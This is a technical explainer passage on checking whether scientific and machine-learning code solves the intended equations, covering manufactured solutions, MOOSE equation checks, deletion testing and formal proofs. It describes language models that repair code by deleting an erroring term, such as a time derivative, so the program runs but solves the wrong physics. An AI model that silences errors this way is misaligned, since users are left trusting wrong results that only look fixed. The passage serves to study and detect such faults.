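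Simulation-based calibration then revealed a separate fault in how the sampler built its path. The fault distorted a covariance parameter, which the comparison of averages did not cover. After the repairs, the team ran 500 to 1,000 simulations for each model, and the ranks were consistent with a flat distribution.

### Manufactured solutions and convergence order

Simulations often solve differential equations that have no known solution. A tester can choose a smooth function as the solution, substitute it into the equation to find the source term that would produce it, and run the solver with that source. The output should match the chosen function. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) used this method, called manufactured solutions, to check a collection of solvers.

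Take a substance that diffuses along a rod and decays, with its concentration u held at zero at both ends:

−u″ + ku = s

The test uses u = sin(πx) as the exact solution on a rod of length 1. Its second derivative is −π² sin(πx), so the source must be s = (π² + k) sin(πx). With k = 1, the correct peak is 1. If the program omits the decay term ku, the computed peak approaches 1 + 1/π², or about 1.101.

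Even a correct solver has a small error because it works on a grid. Halving the grid spacing h divides the error of a second-order method by about four. If e(h) is the error at spacing h, the observed order is log₂(e(h)/e(h/2)), which should be close to 2. The table shows the error at the peak for a standard second-order solver.

| Grid spacing | Error with the decay term | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
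| 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.1104 |
| 0.05 | 0.0019 | 0.1036 |
| 0.025 | 0.0005 | 0.1019 |

The correct program has an observed order of 2, while the faulty program's is below 0.1 because its error levels off.

A simpler test, self-convergence, compares the runs with one another and needs no known solution. It misses the fault because the faulty program still converges at the expected rate, though to the solution of the wrong equation. The computed peak changes by 0.0068 between the first two grids and by 0.0017 between the next two, a decrease by the expected factor of four.

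The source term must be derived from the specification. If an assistant derives it from an equation that lacks the decay term, the faulty program passes and a correct one fails. The same limit applies to TMAP8, because the published model also lacked the missing term. The chosen solution must also make the effect of every term large enough to detect. With k = 0.001, omitting the decay term would change the peak by only 0.0001, which the grid error in the table would hide, so a larger k is better for the test.

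### Checking the equations that the code solves

Some simulation tools let users check the equation without solving it. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses MOOSE, a platform on which users describe a simulation by listing named objects in an input file. Each object adds a known term or boundary condition, so a program can read the file, rebuild the equation and compare it with the intended one.

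Song and colleagues tested language models on 220 simulation requests. They scored each file by the weighted share of terms, boundary conditions and other features that matched, and counted a score of at least 0.85 as right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first repaired its files using only messages from running them. Of the 220 files, 83.2% then ran, but 40.0% ran with the wrong physics. When the model received a list of mismatches in the equation instead, 91.4% ran and 31.4% were wrong. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash improved by similar amounts. (A file could count as running if no error appeared within two seconds, so these runs did not all finish.)

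Models can introduce omissions when they repair code based on error messages, because they commonly delete the part of a file that refers to something undefined. In one example, a model deleted the time-derivative term. The error disappeared, but the program then solved for a steady state instead of following the process over time.

The check is poor at catching wrong numerical values. Among 766 imperfect files, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or material properties, and these files scored 0.94 on average. In the ridge example, a similar check could confirm that the objective has a penalty but might miss that λ is 100 times too small. In normal use, a language model also infers the intended equation from the request, so a term it omits at that step will be missing from both sides of the comparison. The method also depends on a tool with named parts. Small trials with four other simulation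 tools were promising, but ordinary Python code has no list of named parts.

### The deletion test

A test suite can contain many tests and still pass when a particular term is missing. In a deletion test, the tester deletes one term from a copy of the program, runs the suite and checks that at least one test fails. The tester then restores the term and repeats the process with the next one.

Suppose the suite for `fit_ridge` checks only the shape of the weights, their response to shuffled rows and the speed of the fit. An assistant could delete the penalty term, `lam * np.eye(p)`, in a later edit and every test would still pass. Adding the comparison with the enlarged data set would catch the deletion. A tester who deletes the term to check the suite should also read the failure message, because a test might fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a rule against unused arguments.

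Software engineers call the general technique mutation testing. Gwardys used it to evaluate the torchtest2 library, planting 17 kinds of silent fault in working neural networks. Two of the precautions are useful for any deletion test. Gwardys counted an alarm only if the original network had not already triggered it, and included a control edit that changed nothing and so should not cause a new alarm.

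On 191 networks not used in its development, torchtest2 caught 78% of the planted faults. An older set of checks caught 40%, and testing whether a network could fit one batch caught 22%. Real faults were harder to catch. Gwardys examined 28 reproducible PyTorch problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow, of which nine were silent errors. The library flagged three of the nine. It could not detect the other six because they were outside the model, for example in code that shuffled the inputs and the labels separately. A penalty is often applied in the training loop or the optimiser, so a tool that examines only the model could miss it for the same reason.

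TrainCheck, another tool that Gwardys describes, covers more of the surrounding code. It records correct training runs, infers rules that they all follow and checks whether a new run breaks them. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors, each within one training step. However, it needs correct runs to learn from. If those runs also lack the penalty, nothing in them would lead it to infer a rule that requires one.

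The deletion test is similarly limited because it cannot reveal a penalty that was never in the program. It also cannot show that a term is correct, only that the tests are sensitive to it. The tester should therefore check the code against the specification's list of terms before deleting anything.

### What machine-checked proof adds

A formal proof can cover every input within stated limits, not just the ones somebody tests, and a computer can check each step. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

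The proofs cover only the properties stated in them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they concern whether programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They apply to 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one type of processor and operating system.

A proof of this kind would not expose the missing penalty, since the shortened `fit_ridge` can run without crashing and still return the wrong weights. Somebody would have to state the property that matters, for example that the returned weights satisfy

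(XᵀX/n + λI) w = Xᵀy/n

to within a given rounding error. A program could include this as an assertion, and a proof that the assertion never fails would then cover the penalty for all permitted inputs. Proving it would be harder than proving the absence of crashes, because it involves bounding the rounding errors. It would also depend on who wrote the equation. If an assistant left out λI, the computer could check a perfectly valid proof that the program performs ordinary least squares.
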